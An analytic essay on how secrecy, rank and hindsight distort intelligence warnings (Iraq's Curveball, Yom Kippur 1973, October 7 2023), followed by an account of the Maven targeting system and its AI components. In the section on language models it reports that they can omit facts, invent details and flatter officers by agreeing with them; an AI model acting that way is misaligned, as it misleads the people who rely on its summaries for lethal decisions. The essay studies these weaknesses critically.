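INR did not dissent on biological weapons, perhaps partly because agencies had unequal access to the evidence. Several agencies could compare the tubes with the declared rockets, but the messages about Curveball's behaviour stayed inside the CIA. An agency can't easily dissent over a source when it doesn't know that anyone doubts him. INR's analysts may also have found the biological case more plausible.

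The estimate's readers learned little about how weak the biological evidence was. The estimate described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant only that what he described was technically plausible. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), whose conclusions OnTheIssues reprints, found that the statement "Baghdad has biological weapons" overstated what the agencies knew and that the estimate didn't explain the uncertainties behind it.

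The public version was worded even more confidently than the secret estimate. When officials turned the estimate into a white paper, they removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, they told the committee's staff that this was a stylistic change, made because the paper would represent the whole government, not just the intelligence agencies. But without those phrases, readers could easily mistake the analysts' inferences for established facts.

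### Trusting a report because it is secret

People may also rate information more highly just because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, participants read documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated them relatively better when they were secret. The third, which also used a National Security Council document, had a similar result.

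In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, two of the researchers described some of the material, including two real 1995 policy papers about whether the United States should act to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They reported that people rated otherwise identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret, and thought decisions based on it were wiser.

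Secret information can deserve extra trust, since an informant inside a ministry may know things that no newspaper can find out. But classification reflects the damage that disclosure would do, so a false report can be as highly classified as a true one. To judge how much extra trust the label deserves, readers would need a record of how often secret reports had turned out to be right, and few have one. The experiments show that the label can affect judgement, but their participants weren't responsible for a real decision. Analysts who handle secret reports every day might be less impressed by the label, or they might have come to rely on it.

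Officials can get a similar effect by revealing only part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues, based on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, that anonymous official disclosures can increase public support for using force because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding.

### Fewer critics and slower corrections

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. Later that month INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, warned other agencies that it doubted the documents were genuine. CIA analysts didn't obtain copies until months later, and meanwhile they kept repeating the claim to policymakers without mentioning INR's doubts.

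The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They contained misspelled words, forged signatures and wrong official titles. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun. CIA analysts could have asked for the papers in October, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. Still, the case shows how quickly a new reader can find an error that a claim's regular users have missed. Outside researchers cannot check classified tests of AI decision-support systems in this way.

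Sharing intelligence more widely might also have helped before 2001. On 4 December 1998 President Clinton received a secret briefing about a possible al-Qaeda plan to hijack aircraft and bargain for the release of prisoners. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* suggested that showing the briefing to more people, including key members of Congress, might have drawn attention to the need for better airport and airline security. That judgement was made in hindsight, and a warning about hostage-taking wouldn't necessarily have led to defences against suicide hijackers.

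Corrections came slowly even inside the CIA. By the end of October 2003, its analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's story was false. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. Relatives said, and travel records later confirmed, that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. CIA officers did not question him until March 2004, and the agency formally withdrew his reports in May, more than a year after the invasion.

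Some analysts told the WMD Commission that managers had delayed retracting Curveball's reports because they worried about how it would look to their superiors and in Washington. The CIA's inspector general gave less damning reasons. Managers wanted the investigators in Iraq to finish, the agency was still seeking access to Curveball, and its own analysts disagreed. Whatever the main cause, people outside government couldn't press for a faster decision because they hadn't seen the reports. The agencies also had no electronic record of which papers and briefings relied on which sources, so they could withdraw a report without learning everything that was based on it.

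### What secrecy protects

War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* argues, by contrast, that secrecy protects sources and methods, and that it can improve decisions because advisers are more willing to tell leaders unwelcome things in private. The Iraq case gives some support to both claims.

In January 2003 CIA officers warned that if Curveball's identity became known, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. But the estimate's cleared readers needed to know that one man had supplied almost all the evidence on mobile laboratories, that the agencies couldn't question him freely, and that his handlers found him hard to manage. The estimate could have included all this without identifying him.

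Even analysts sometimes knew less about sources than they needed to. The New York Times (2004) reported that the details withheld from analysts included sources' names and their links to exile organisations. The CIA responded by requiring its operations officers to tell analysts more about who sources were and what might motivate them.

The 9/11 commissioners proposed that whoever first writes a report should separate the information from its source. As many people as possible would see the information, and anyone who needed more could ask for it, with each request recorded. This would have suited the facts about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, which were useful even to people who didn't know how the CIA had obtained them. It works less well when the information identifies the source, as with a remark made in a room with only three people. And if reports omit the source,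 readers still can't tell whether ten reports come from ten people or one. They would need at least a stable codename for each source and a note of any doubts about that source.

The lunch about Curveball supports the claim that secrecy encourages frankness. The foreign representative spoke openly because the conversation was private, and he made clear that his service would say something different in public. INR also set out its disagreement in a classified document. But private frankness could help Powell only if somebody passed it on, and the handling service's doubts never reached him.

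Governments can also publish a conclusion while protecting its source. *Intelligence and War* (Rovner, 2022) recounts how American and British agencies publicly described Russian intentions before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and gave details of suspected Russian plans to invent a pretext for war. Outsiders could then compare the warnings with what Russia did, but they couldn't tell whether the agencies had lost any sources because of the disclosures.

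## How rank discourages dissent

The State Department's intelligence bureau could object openly to part of the Iraq estimate because its analysts didn't work for the people they disagreed with. A sergeant who thinks a colonel has misread the evidence is less free to object, because the colonel can decide who sees the sergeant's report and may have a say in the sergeant's next posting.

Dissent means telling someone who can change a decision that you disagree with it, so complaining to colleagues doesn't count. Rank can stop dissent in four ways. An analyst may decide to say nothing (self-censorship). Officers further up may shorten a warning, soften it or leave it out of their own reports (filtering). A superior committed to another view may hear the warning and reject it. Finally, the organisation may punish the person who spoke, which mostly affects later warnings because the rest of the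 unit sees the punishment.

Inquiries find some of these more easily than others, because a rejected memorandum stays in a file but an analyst who kept quiet leaves no document. Filtering is also easy to miss, because each officer may do only a little of it, and with good reason, since nobody can read every report. If a warning has to get past five officers, and each passes on four in five such warnings, it reaches the top about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The wording of warnings also weakens along the way, as happened with the doubts about Curveball.

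### Why people keep quiet

Most research on silence at work comes from civilian organisations. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) reports interviews with 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept a concern from their boss. The most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation and damaging relationships they valued.

National culture explains less of employees' silence than one might expect. Knoll et al. (2021) compared employees' motives for silence across 33 countries and found links with power distance, or how far a society accepts unequal power. But the links were more complicated than people commonly assume and didn't always fit national stereotypes.

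How much speaking up helps also depends on who hears it. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) found that units of American credit unions did better when employees took their ideas to a manager who could act on them, and worse when they took them to co-workers who couldn't. Poor performance may partly cause the second pattern, since people in a badly run unit have more to complain about among themselves.

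There is less evidence from inside armed forces. One survey of 374 military and civilian staff at the Netherlands Ministry of Defence was about confronting co-workers who behaved badly, which carries a different risk from telling a commander that his assessment is wrong. Silence is probably more common in an army than in a credit union, because a soldier can't simply resign and years of training reward obedience. But soldiers also have an unusually strong reason to speak up, since their superiors' mistakes may kill them.

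### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how advisers suppress their doubts in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. His examples included the Kennedy administration's failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961 and the American escalation in Vietnam. Janis thought groupthink most likely when a cohesive group under stress had little contact with outside experts, no methodical way of working and a leader who stated his preference early. Members then censor themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who still objects. Some become what he called "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

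Later tests supported only parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers gave small teams of students a difficult problem to discuss. Teams whose leaders invited every view proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own. Team cohesion made no clear difference, although it was central to the theory. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated the group dynamics in ten historical decisions. Faulty procedures and organisation predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress didn't. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that Janis hadn't had. He concluded that the presidents' political calculations explained more about the decisions than group pressure did.

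Janis mostly studied decisions that had turned out badly, and knowing the outcome may have biased his interpretation of the discussions. His theory also concerns a few advisers in one room, so it is little help in explaining cases where a sergeant's warning never reaches that room. The finding about leaders who announce their view early seems the most useful one for a chain of command, where subordinates usually know what the commander thinks before they start writing.

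### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli Military Intelligence had said until that morning that war was unlikely. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the surprise, put much of the blame on a theory that Israeli officers called "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt didn't yet have the aircraft, so analysts concluded that neither country would attack.

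Analysts held on to the theory after it had become obsolete by finding an innocent explanation for each new sign of war. They took the Syrian build-up for a defensive measure and the Egyptian one for an exercise. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an assessment of 2 October that opens with information about a coming Syrian attack on the Golan Heights. The assessment details the Syrian army's preparations, then states that the Syrians were far from believing they could succeed alone.

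Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov was a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, which faced Egypt. On 1 October and again on 3 October, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers on Egypt's preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia did not send them on. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, which draws on the commission's declassified records, reports that another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

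Siman-Tov's papers might have changed little even if they had reached Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence. He had plenty of other warnings, and on 5 October his branch still rated war as "low probability". The commissioners described him as brilliant, very sure of himself and ready to act as "final arbiter" of intelligence. Only his branch assessed intelligence for the government, so ministers had no other assessment to compare with his. He had promised the army enough notice to call up its reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. At about 04:30 on the morning of the attack, he announced that war would start at 18:00, but it started at about 14:00.

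Egypt had massed troops along the Suez Canal in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, each time for what turned out to be exercises. Zeira said in his defence that an officer who sees the same thing a fourth time takes it as "data of a drill", according to testimony quoted in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. In the spring of 1973 the chief of staff had raised the army's alert while Zeira maintained that war was unlikely, and Zeira had been right. That success probably made him harder to challenge in October.

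Historians also disagree about how much to blame the intelligence officers. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* argues that Israel's political leaders made the wrong decision because they believed that even the worst case couldn't be very bad. The commissioners judged the politicians less harshly, deciding that the defence minister had no duty to order more precautions than his generals recommended.

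### Israel in 2023

Israeli officers studied the 1973 failure for fifty years. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and its fighters took around 250 hostages. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's first inquiries, published in February 2025, judged the surprise more severe than the one in 1973.

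Israeli intelligence already had the attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". The table draws on four accounts. ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports testimony to a military panel under retired Major General Roni Numa. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) is a study of the failure for an American research institute. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* covers one officer's part in the failure, and Michigan Public (2025) summarises the inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service.

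| When | What Israeli intelligence had | What officers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An early, conceptual version of the plan | Told the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu |
| May 2022 | A detailed, operational version | Discussed it twice that year in the Operations Directorate and added no forces |
| November 2022 | The same plan | Gave a large above-ground assault one page of about 60 in a Southern Command paper, which called it a "raid" |
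| July 2023 | A report that elite Hamas battalions were practising the capture of Israeli villages twice a week | Rejected it; a lieutenant colonel called such warnings "imaginary" |
| Late September 2023 | New warnings from the same analyst | Put off a discussion until after the Sukkot holiday |
| 5 to 7 October 2023 | Signs that Hamas members were activating 45 Israeli SIM cards | Discounted them, because much the same had happened a year earlier |

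The attack came the morning after Sukkot ended.

The analyst behind the warnings of July and September, whom the Israeli press usually calls V., was a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. She didn't censor herself, writing in July, "This is a plan designed to start a war". But she sent her warnings by email, and they didn't get past mid-level officers. Hanauer and Connell also describe a fear of being punished for insubordination or alarmism. That fear may have kept others quiet, though such silence is hard to document.

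Filtering kept Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, from even the chief of staff. Herzi Halevi took that post in January 2023 and visited Southern Command that month, but nobody there told him about the plan. He learned of it in late October, after the war had begun. ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody briefed the head of the Operations Division either. Some senior officers who read the plan in its final year didn't know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the Numa panel's discussions told ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border if commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan.

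Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. They believed Hamas was weak, afraid of Israeli retaliation and content with the money Gazans earned working in Israel. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026) reported in July that, according to the panel's preliminary findings, this view had lasted under three chiefs of staff, so replacing one stubborn general would probably not have been enough.

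Accounts differ on how many people disagreed. Hanauer and Connell, who worked largely from press reports, write that many working-level analysts and border observers correctly judged that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Witnesses told the Numa panel that only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. Both may be right, since an observer can report a suspicious exercise without having seen Jericho Wall. The lower figure fits the view of the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026). Bar-Joseph says that many people in Military Intelligence saw the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Even the red teams that Southern Command set up shortly before the attack largely agreed with the prevailing view.

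The border observers, young women who watched Gaza through cameras, had reported militants driving vans, lorries and motorcycles near the fence, apparently training for a raid. Hamas killed fifteen of the observers at their base and took seven hostage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* (2025). Hanauer and Connell think officers discounted the observers partly because they were women, as well as because they were junior.

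In November 2025 a committee of experts under retired Major General Sami Turgeman finished reviewing the army's inquiries. According to Israel National News, the committee identified six main causes, including the mistaken view of Hamas, the neglect of Jericho Wall and a flawed organisational culture. It stressed that Israel hadn't lacked intelligence, and that proper analysis of what the army already had could have prompted an alert.

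### What the inquiries found about technology

The February 2025 findings also included overreliance on technological surveillance (Center for Israel Education, 2025). Israel had spent about $1.5 billion on a border wall with sensors and remotely controlled machine guns. Hamas cut the power to the sensors or destroyed them at the start of the attack. Hanauer and Connell point out that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' notice.

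Confidence in the wall probably made other cuts seem safe. In 2021 Unit 8200 reduced its staff on Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and at weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. The attackers used handheld radios on 7 October. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* reports that Numa said in 2026 he had been shocked to find "very serious people" who thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the speakers' culture.

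V. was a signals analyst, so some of the best warnings came from intercepted communications. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that technical collection failed and human judgement would have worked. The army had too few people who could interpret such material, and too few superiors who took them seriously. Transcription software may produce an accurate text, but it doesn't give a junior analyst more influence over a colonel.

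### Who paid for being wrong

The army closed its inquiries on 4 October 2026. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that at the conference marking the closure, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate and warned his generals against "people-pleasing discourse". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had told V. that the attack was a "completely imaginary scenario", had by then lost his army post. The army had also removed the former heads of intelligence, operations and Southern Command from reserve duty, according to DW.

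In this case the army eventually rewarded the dissenter and punished people who had been wrong. But the officer received the reprimand in 1973 and the certificate only three years after the attack. An analyst who disagrees with a colonel has to face the colonel the next morning, long before receiving any credit for being right.

### When leaders want a particular answer

Politicisation means bending an intelligence judgement towards what leaders want to hear, even if they haven't asked for it. Jones and Geist Pinfold argue in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that Israel's agencies deferred to the mistaken assumptions and short-sighted priorities of the prime minister's office. Such deference is hard to separate from honest error, because many of the officers seem to have shared the prime minister's assumptions.

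In April 2025, the National Intelligence Council, which writes the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed that it was, and had used the claim to justify deporting alleged gang members under a wartime law of 1798. Analysts at the FBI partly disagreed with the council, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, fired the council's acting head, Michael Collins, and his deputy.

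Gabbard's office said that the people she removed had politicised intelligence, and officials cited complaints that Collins was politically biased. Critics thought she had punished the council for contradicting the President. They pointed to emails, reported by The New York Times, in which her acting chief of staff asked for the document to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or Trump.

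In June, the Defense Intelligence Agency made a preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. President Trump was saying that the strikes had obliterated it, and his administration objected that the assessment was early, held with low confidence and leaked to the press. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

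The timing makes the critics' reading plausible, especially in the first case, where the emails show pressure on a particular text. It is weaker evidence about Kruse, since Hegseth also removed two senior officers who had not written about Iran at about the same time. In both cases the firings came too late to change the unwelcome judgement, which the analysts had already delivered. Any damage would appear in later assessments, as cautious wording that an outsider couldn't distinguish from real doubt. An administration is also entitled to replace officials it doesn't trust, and analysts can slant their work against a president as well as towards him. But when the explanation is as brief as "loss of confidence", other analysts have to guess the reason for the firing, and the most recent unwelcome report is an obvious guess.

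### The case for hierarchy

Armed forces can't let everyone act on their own reading of the evidence. A battery commander who wrongly decides that a war has started may start one. Hierarchy also keeps officers answerable. The Agranat Commission could recommend removing Zeira and the chief of staff because it was clear what each was responsible for.

The more awkward argument is that most dissenting warnings are wrong. Suppose an army receives 50 warnings of a surprise attack over ten years, all against the official view, and only one proves correct. An officer who rejected all of them would have been right 98 percent of the time and would have saved the army 49 needless call-ups of its reserves. Call-ups take people from their jobs, can alarm the other side and make the next warning less believable.

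However, an officer who doubts a warning can still take a small precaution. As with the decision to fire on an aircraft, the threshold depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. If an unanswered attack would be a thousand times worse than the burden of posting a few more companies on the border, a probability of about 0.1 percent justifies posting them. A 2 percent chance of attack is well above that threshold. A full mobilisation is a far greater burden and would need stronger evidence.

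These arguments mainly support obedience once a commander has decided, and much less the withholding of objections beforehand. Somebody must choose which objections the commander hears, since 50 urgent warnings would also use up attention. But in the Israeli case, the chief of staff would have needed only a few minutes to learn that Hamas had a detailed plan to overrun the border.

### What hindsight does to the record

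People who know how a story ended find it hard to remember how uncertain it once looked. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't heard it.

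Inquiries into surprise attacks can make the same error. Investigators work backwards from the attack to the reports that foretold it, and those reports then stand out far more than they did among everything else that arrived each day. Warnings of attacks that never came get no inquiry. Hamas had activated about as many SIM cards a year earlier as it did in October 2023, and no attack had followed, so the October activations were a less obvious alarm at the time than they now seem.

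According to ynetnews, Raad Saad, who drew up Hamas's operational plan for the attack, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza and bring Hamas down. Israeli officers who thought Hamas would be deterred reasoned much as he did, but they wrongly assumed that Hamas's leaders would agree with him.

Turgeman's committee rated only nine of the army's 25 inquiries as thorough and reliable, ynetnews reports, and found eleven incomplete and five unfit to learn from. Neither Turgeman nor Numa could examine the political leadership, and three years after the attack Israel still had no state commission like Agranat's. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that critics of the government fear that evidence will be lost and testimony will become confused as the delay continues.

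Hindsight can also make a sound warning look mistaken. The army's wartime investigations suggest that Hamas came close to carrying out Jericho Wall around the spring holidays of 2022 and again in 2023, and Israeli intelligence did not notice either time. If V. had warned of an attack in April 2023, her superiors would have recorded a false alarm and had one more reason to ignore her in September.

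## How an AI system produces a recommended target

V.'s warnings reached only the mid-level officers who decided what went higher. In many American headquarters, software now does some of that sorting before an officer reads anything. The Maven Smart System gathers intelligence, marks possible targets on a map, suggests how to strike them and presents the result for someone to accept or reject. Other AI decision-support systems include Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. More is public about Maven than about most such systems, but that information is mostly about its speed, with very little about how often it is right.

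### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones collected more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent 16-hour days searching the footage for small signs of danger. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

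The first image-recognition models were crude. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Microsoft once had so much trouble distinguishing types of object, some only three pixels across, that it settled for two classes, people and vehicles. The Pentagon had wanted to tell men, women and children apart. The models improved after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and American analysts began looking for Russian equipment. In one case the analysts reported what they took to be a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

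Palantir built the Maven Smart System to combine such models with other intelligence in one interface. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test went rather badly. Soldiers and developers then revised it in 90-day cycles tied to exercises called Scarlet Dragon (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). A Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO has its own version, which became fully operational in June.

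### From a satellite image to an order

In the earlier example, the army emptied an ammunition depot last spring and the town turned it into a grain market. Software could recommend the building as a target even if almost every step worked as its designers intended.

Maven starts with data feeds. Central Command's version used 179 of them in 2024, according to Manson. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, repeats that figure and lists drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents among the feeds. A feed may deliver an old photograph or wrong coordinates, and two feeds may carry the same informant's story. An officer can spot the old photograph if the screen shows its date, but the repetition is much harder to spot, especially when the original report is in a compartment the officer can't access. Probasco notes that Maven adjusts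 what people see to their role and clearance, so two officers may look at the same target and see different evidence.

Next, computer-vision models search the images. Developers train each model on pictures that people have labelled, and one model may need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The system draws a yellow box around anything that resembles the labelled examples. At the depot, it might box six lorries but label one of them a missile launcher. An officer could look inside the box and see the mistake if the picture was sharp enough. Missed objects are harder to catch because they have no box. A model trained only to find vehicles would draw nothing around the market stalls.

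The software then has to match the lorries with database records about the place. Manson describes the result as "Google Earth for war", a map of dots, each giving the coordinates, the elevation, what is there and whose side it is on. Public accounts reveal little about how Maven makes these matches. In the example, the software links the lorries to the nearest record, which still lists the compound as an ammunition depot. The lorries appear to confirm the record, although they are there to collect grain. The officer sees real vehicles and an official label, but neither shows that nobody has checked the record since the army left. The map also outlines protected sites in blue, but the market isn't on the no-strike list, so it has no outline.

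Detection models usually give each object a score, and the system draws boxes only around objects that score above a threshold. In an invented example, images of a region contain 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. With a low threshold, the model flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles (2 percent of the others), so only about a third of its boxes are correct. With a high threshold, it flags 80 launchers and about 20 other vehicles (0.2 percent), so four in five boxes are correct, but it misses 20 launchers. CSIS does not say where Maven's threshold lies or who sets it. An officer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a box marks a very probable launcher or just something worth checking, and never sees the objects that scored just below the threshold.

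A system might rank targets by military importance, how soon they could move and the strength of the evidence, and somebody has to judge how much weight each deserves. The depot could come third on a list of 300 because ammunition matters to the commander, even though the evidence for it is weak. An officer who sees the rank but not the weights can't tell why the depot is third, and could easily mistake its high rank for strong evidence.

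Pairing the target with a weapon is easier to check. CSIS describes a screen where users compare available aircraft or other units by time to strike, distance and fuel. Out-of-date information can make a poor option look good. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the Army's reports on its own ammunition have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. But a battery with no suitable shells can say so when the order arrives. Favouring the fastest option over a slower one with a smaller blast would be a more serious error, and an officer could notice it only if the screen also compared the likely harm to civilians.

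Finally, a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Stanley began describing the process with the words "Left click, right click, left click", according to Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026). One click may confirm that an object is a lorry, another may propose the site as a target, and another may order the strike. A statement that a person approved the target therefore does not specify what that person checked. After approval, Maven can send the target details and firing orders to artillery units automatically. This prevents typing errors, but it also removes a clerk who might have questioned suspect coordinates, such as a location in the middle of a market.

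Manson also interviewed an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he could see little of why the system had flagged each target.

### What language models added

Large language models, which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language, have extended Maven from finding objects in images to analysing written material, such as informants' reports. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that these models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft plans. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes tools for analysing uploaded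 files, building assistants and helping staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

Manson said in an NPR interview, reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, that Anthropic's model Claude could help with everything short of signing off a target. That includes the steps needed to get approval, so a language model may affect both the recommendation and the case for accepting it.

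A language model's errors are also harder to see than a misplaced box. If an officer asks for a summary of the depot's folder, the model might leave out that the photograph is two years old, or write that the informant confirmed the shells when he had only mentioned a guard. The summary would still read smoothly, so to catch the error the officer would have to open the original reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so an officer who asks why the site is a depot may get a list of reasons without any doubts. Manson says the military knows about invented facts, flattery and bias in these models but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes.

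Claude supplied Maven's language functions from the start because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 the company refused contract terms that would have dropped its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks. Replacing Claude in Maven would require testing the language functions again, because two models can summarise the same folder differently.

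### What the speed figures count

The impressive figures that officials, company executives and journalists have published for Maven measure different things. Probasco's comparison of staff numbers comes from interviews and an exercise her team attended. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, and SoylentNews repeats a later claim by Whitworth, which it credits to The Register. The counts of targets struck come from the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the count for the first four days.

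| Figure | What it counts | When and where | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people instead of 2,000 | Staff in a targeting cell | Army exercises; published in 2024 | A researcher, later repeated by the military |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed | A goal, stated in 2024 and 2025 | Army leaders and Whitworth |
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Output of the software | Palantir conference, March 2026 | Whitworth, at third hand |
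| Under 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Targets that American forces could hit | Manson's book, 2026 | An unnamed NGA official |
| About 2,000 targets in two weeks by one person | Planning work | Iran war; said in March 2026 | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, over 2,000 in 96 hours, 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Iran, 2026 | Central Command and Pentagon officials |

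The best-sourced productivity claim is that 20 people matched 2,000. The 2,000 worked in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while the 20 worked in exercises where units fired at practice targets. The count of 20 also leaves out the developers and image labellers behind the software. Sankar used a different baseline for the same war, saying that 50 to 100 people had planned about 1,000 targets over six months. He was probably talking about planning before the invasion, so his figure doesn't necessarily contradict Probasco's.

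The figure of 1,000 an hour first appeared as an Army leaders' goal for targeting decisions, including decisions to reject a target. By March 2026, Maven could reportedly produce 1,000 recommendations an hour. The software may have reached the goal, or somebody may have reported the goal as an achievement.

The official who spoke of 5,000 targets a day credited computer vision with a tenfold increase and language models with a further fivefold one. The 5,000 figure was apparently an estimate of capacity. Over 38 days in Iran, American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, about a fifteenth of that. Manson points out that even the first day's 1,000 targets can't all be credited to AI. Planners had probably prepared many of them before the war. Aircraft, crews and munitions also limit how many targets a military can hit, however quickly software finds them.

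The official's starting figure of "under 100 a day" is also doubtful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the ordinary process for planning air strikes, which relies heavily on spreadsheets and slides, routinely handles hundreds of targets per cycle. The official's figure may describe only one headquarters or one kind of target, in which case the fiftyfold increase doesn't apply to the American military as a whole.

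None of these figures shows how many targets were what the system said they were.

### The military's case

Supporters of Maven argue that the old method was slow and produced mistakes. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without software, people would never look at most of those images, including some that might show civilians near a target.

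Better records can also prevent pointless operations. Cukor helped bring Palantir's software to Afghanistan in 2011, where it showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare. Before Maven, staff moved information by hand between eight or nine systems and could miscopy a coordinate at each transfer. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in Iran from weeks to hours.

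Several of these advantages could improve accuracy as well as speed. An analyst who no longer spends the morning collecting photographs can use that time to check whether the army has left the depot. But commanders can also use the saved time to approve more targets, and the published results emphasise the number of targets struck.

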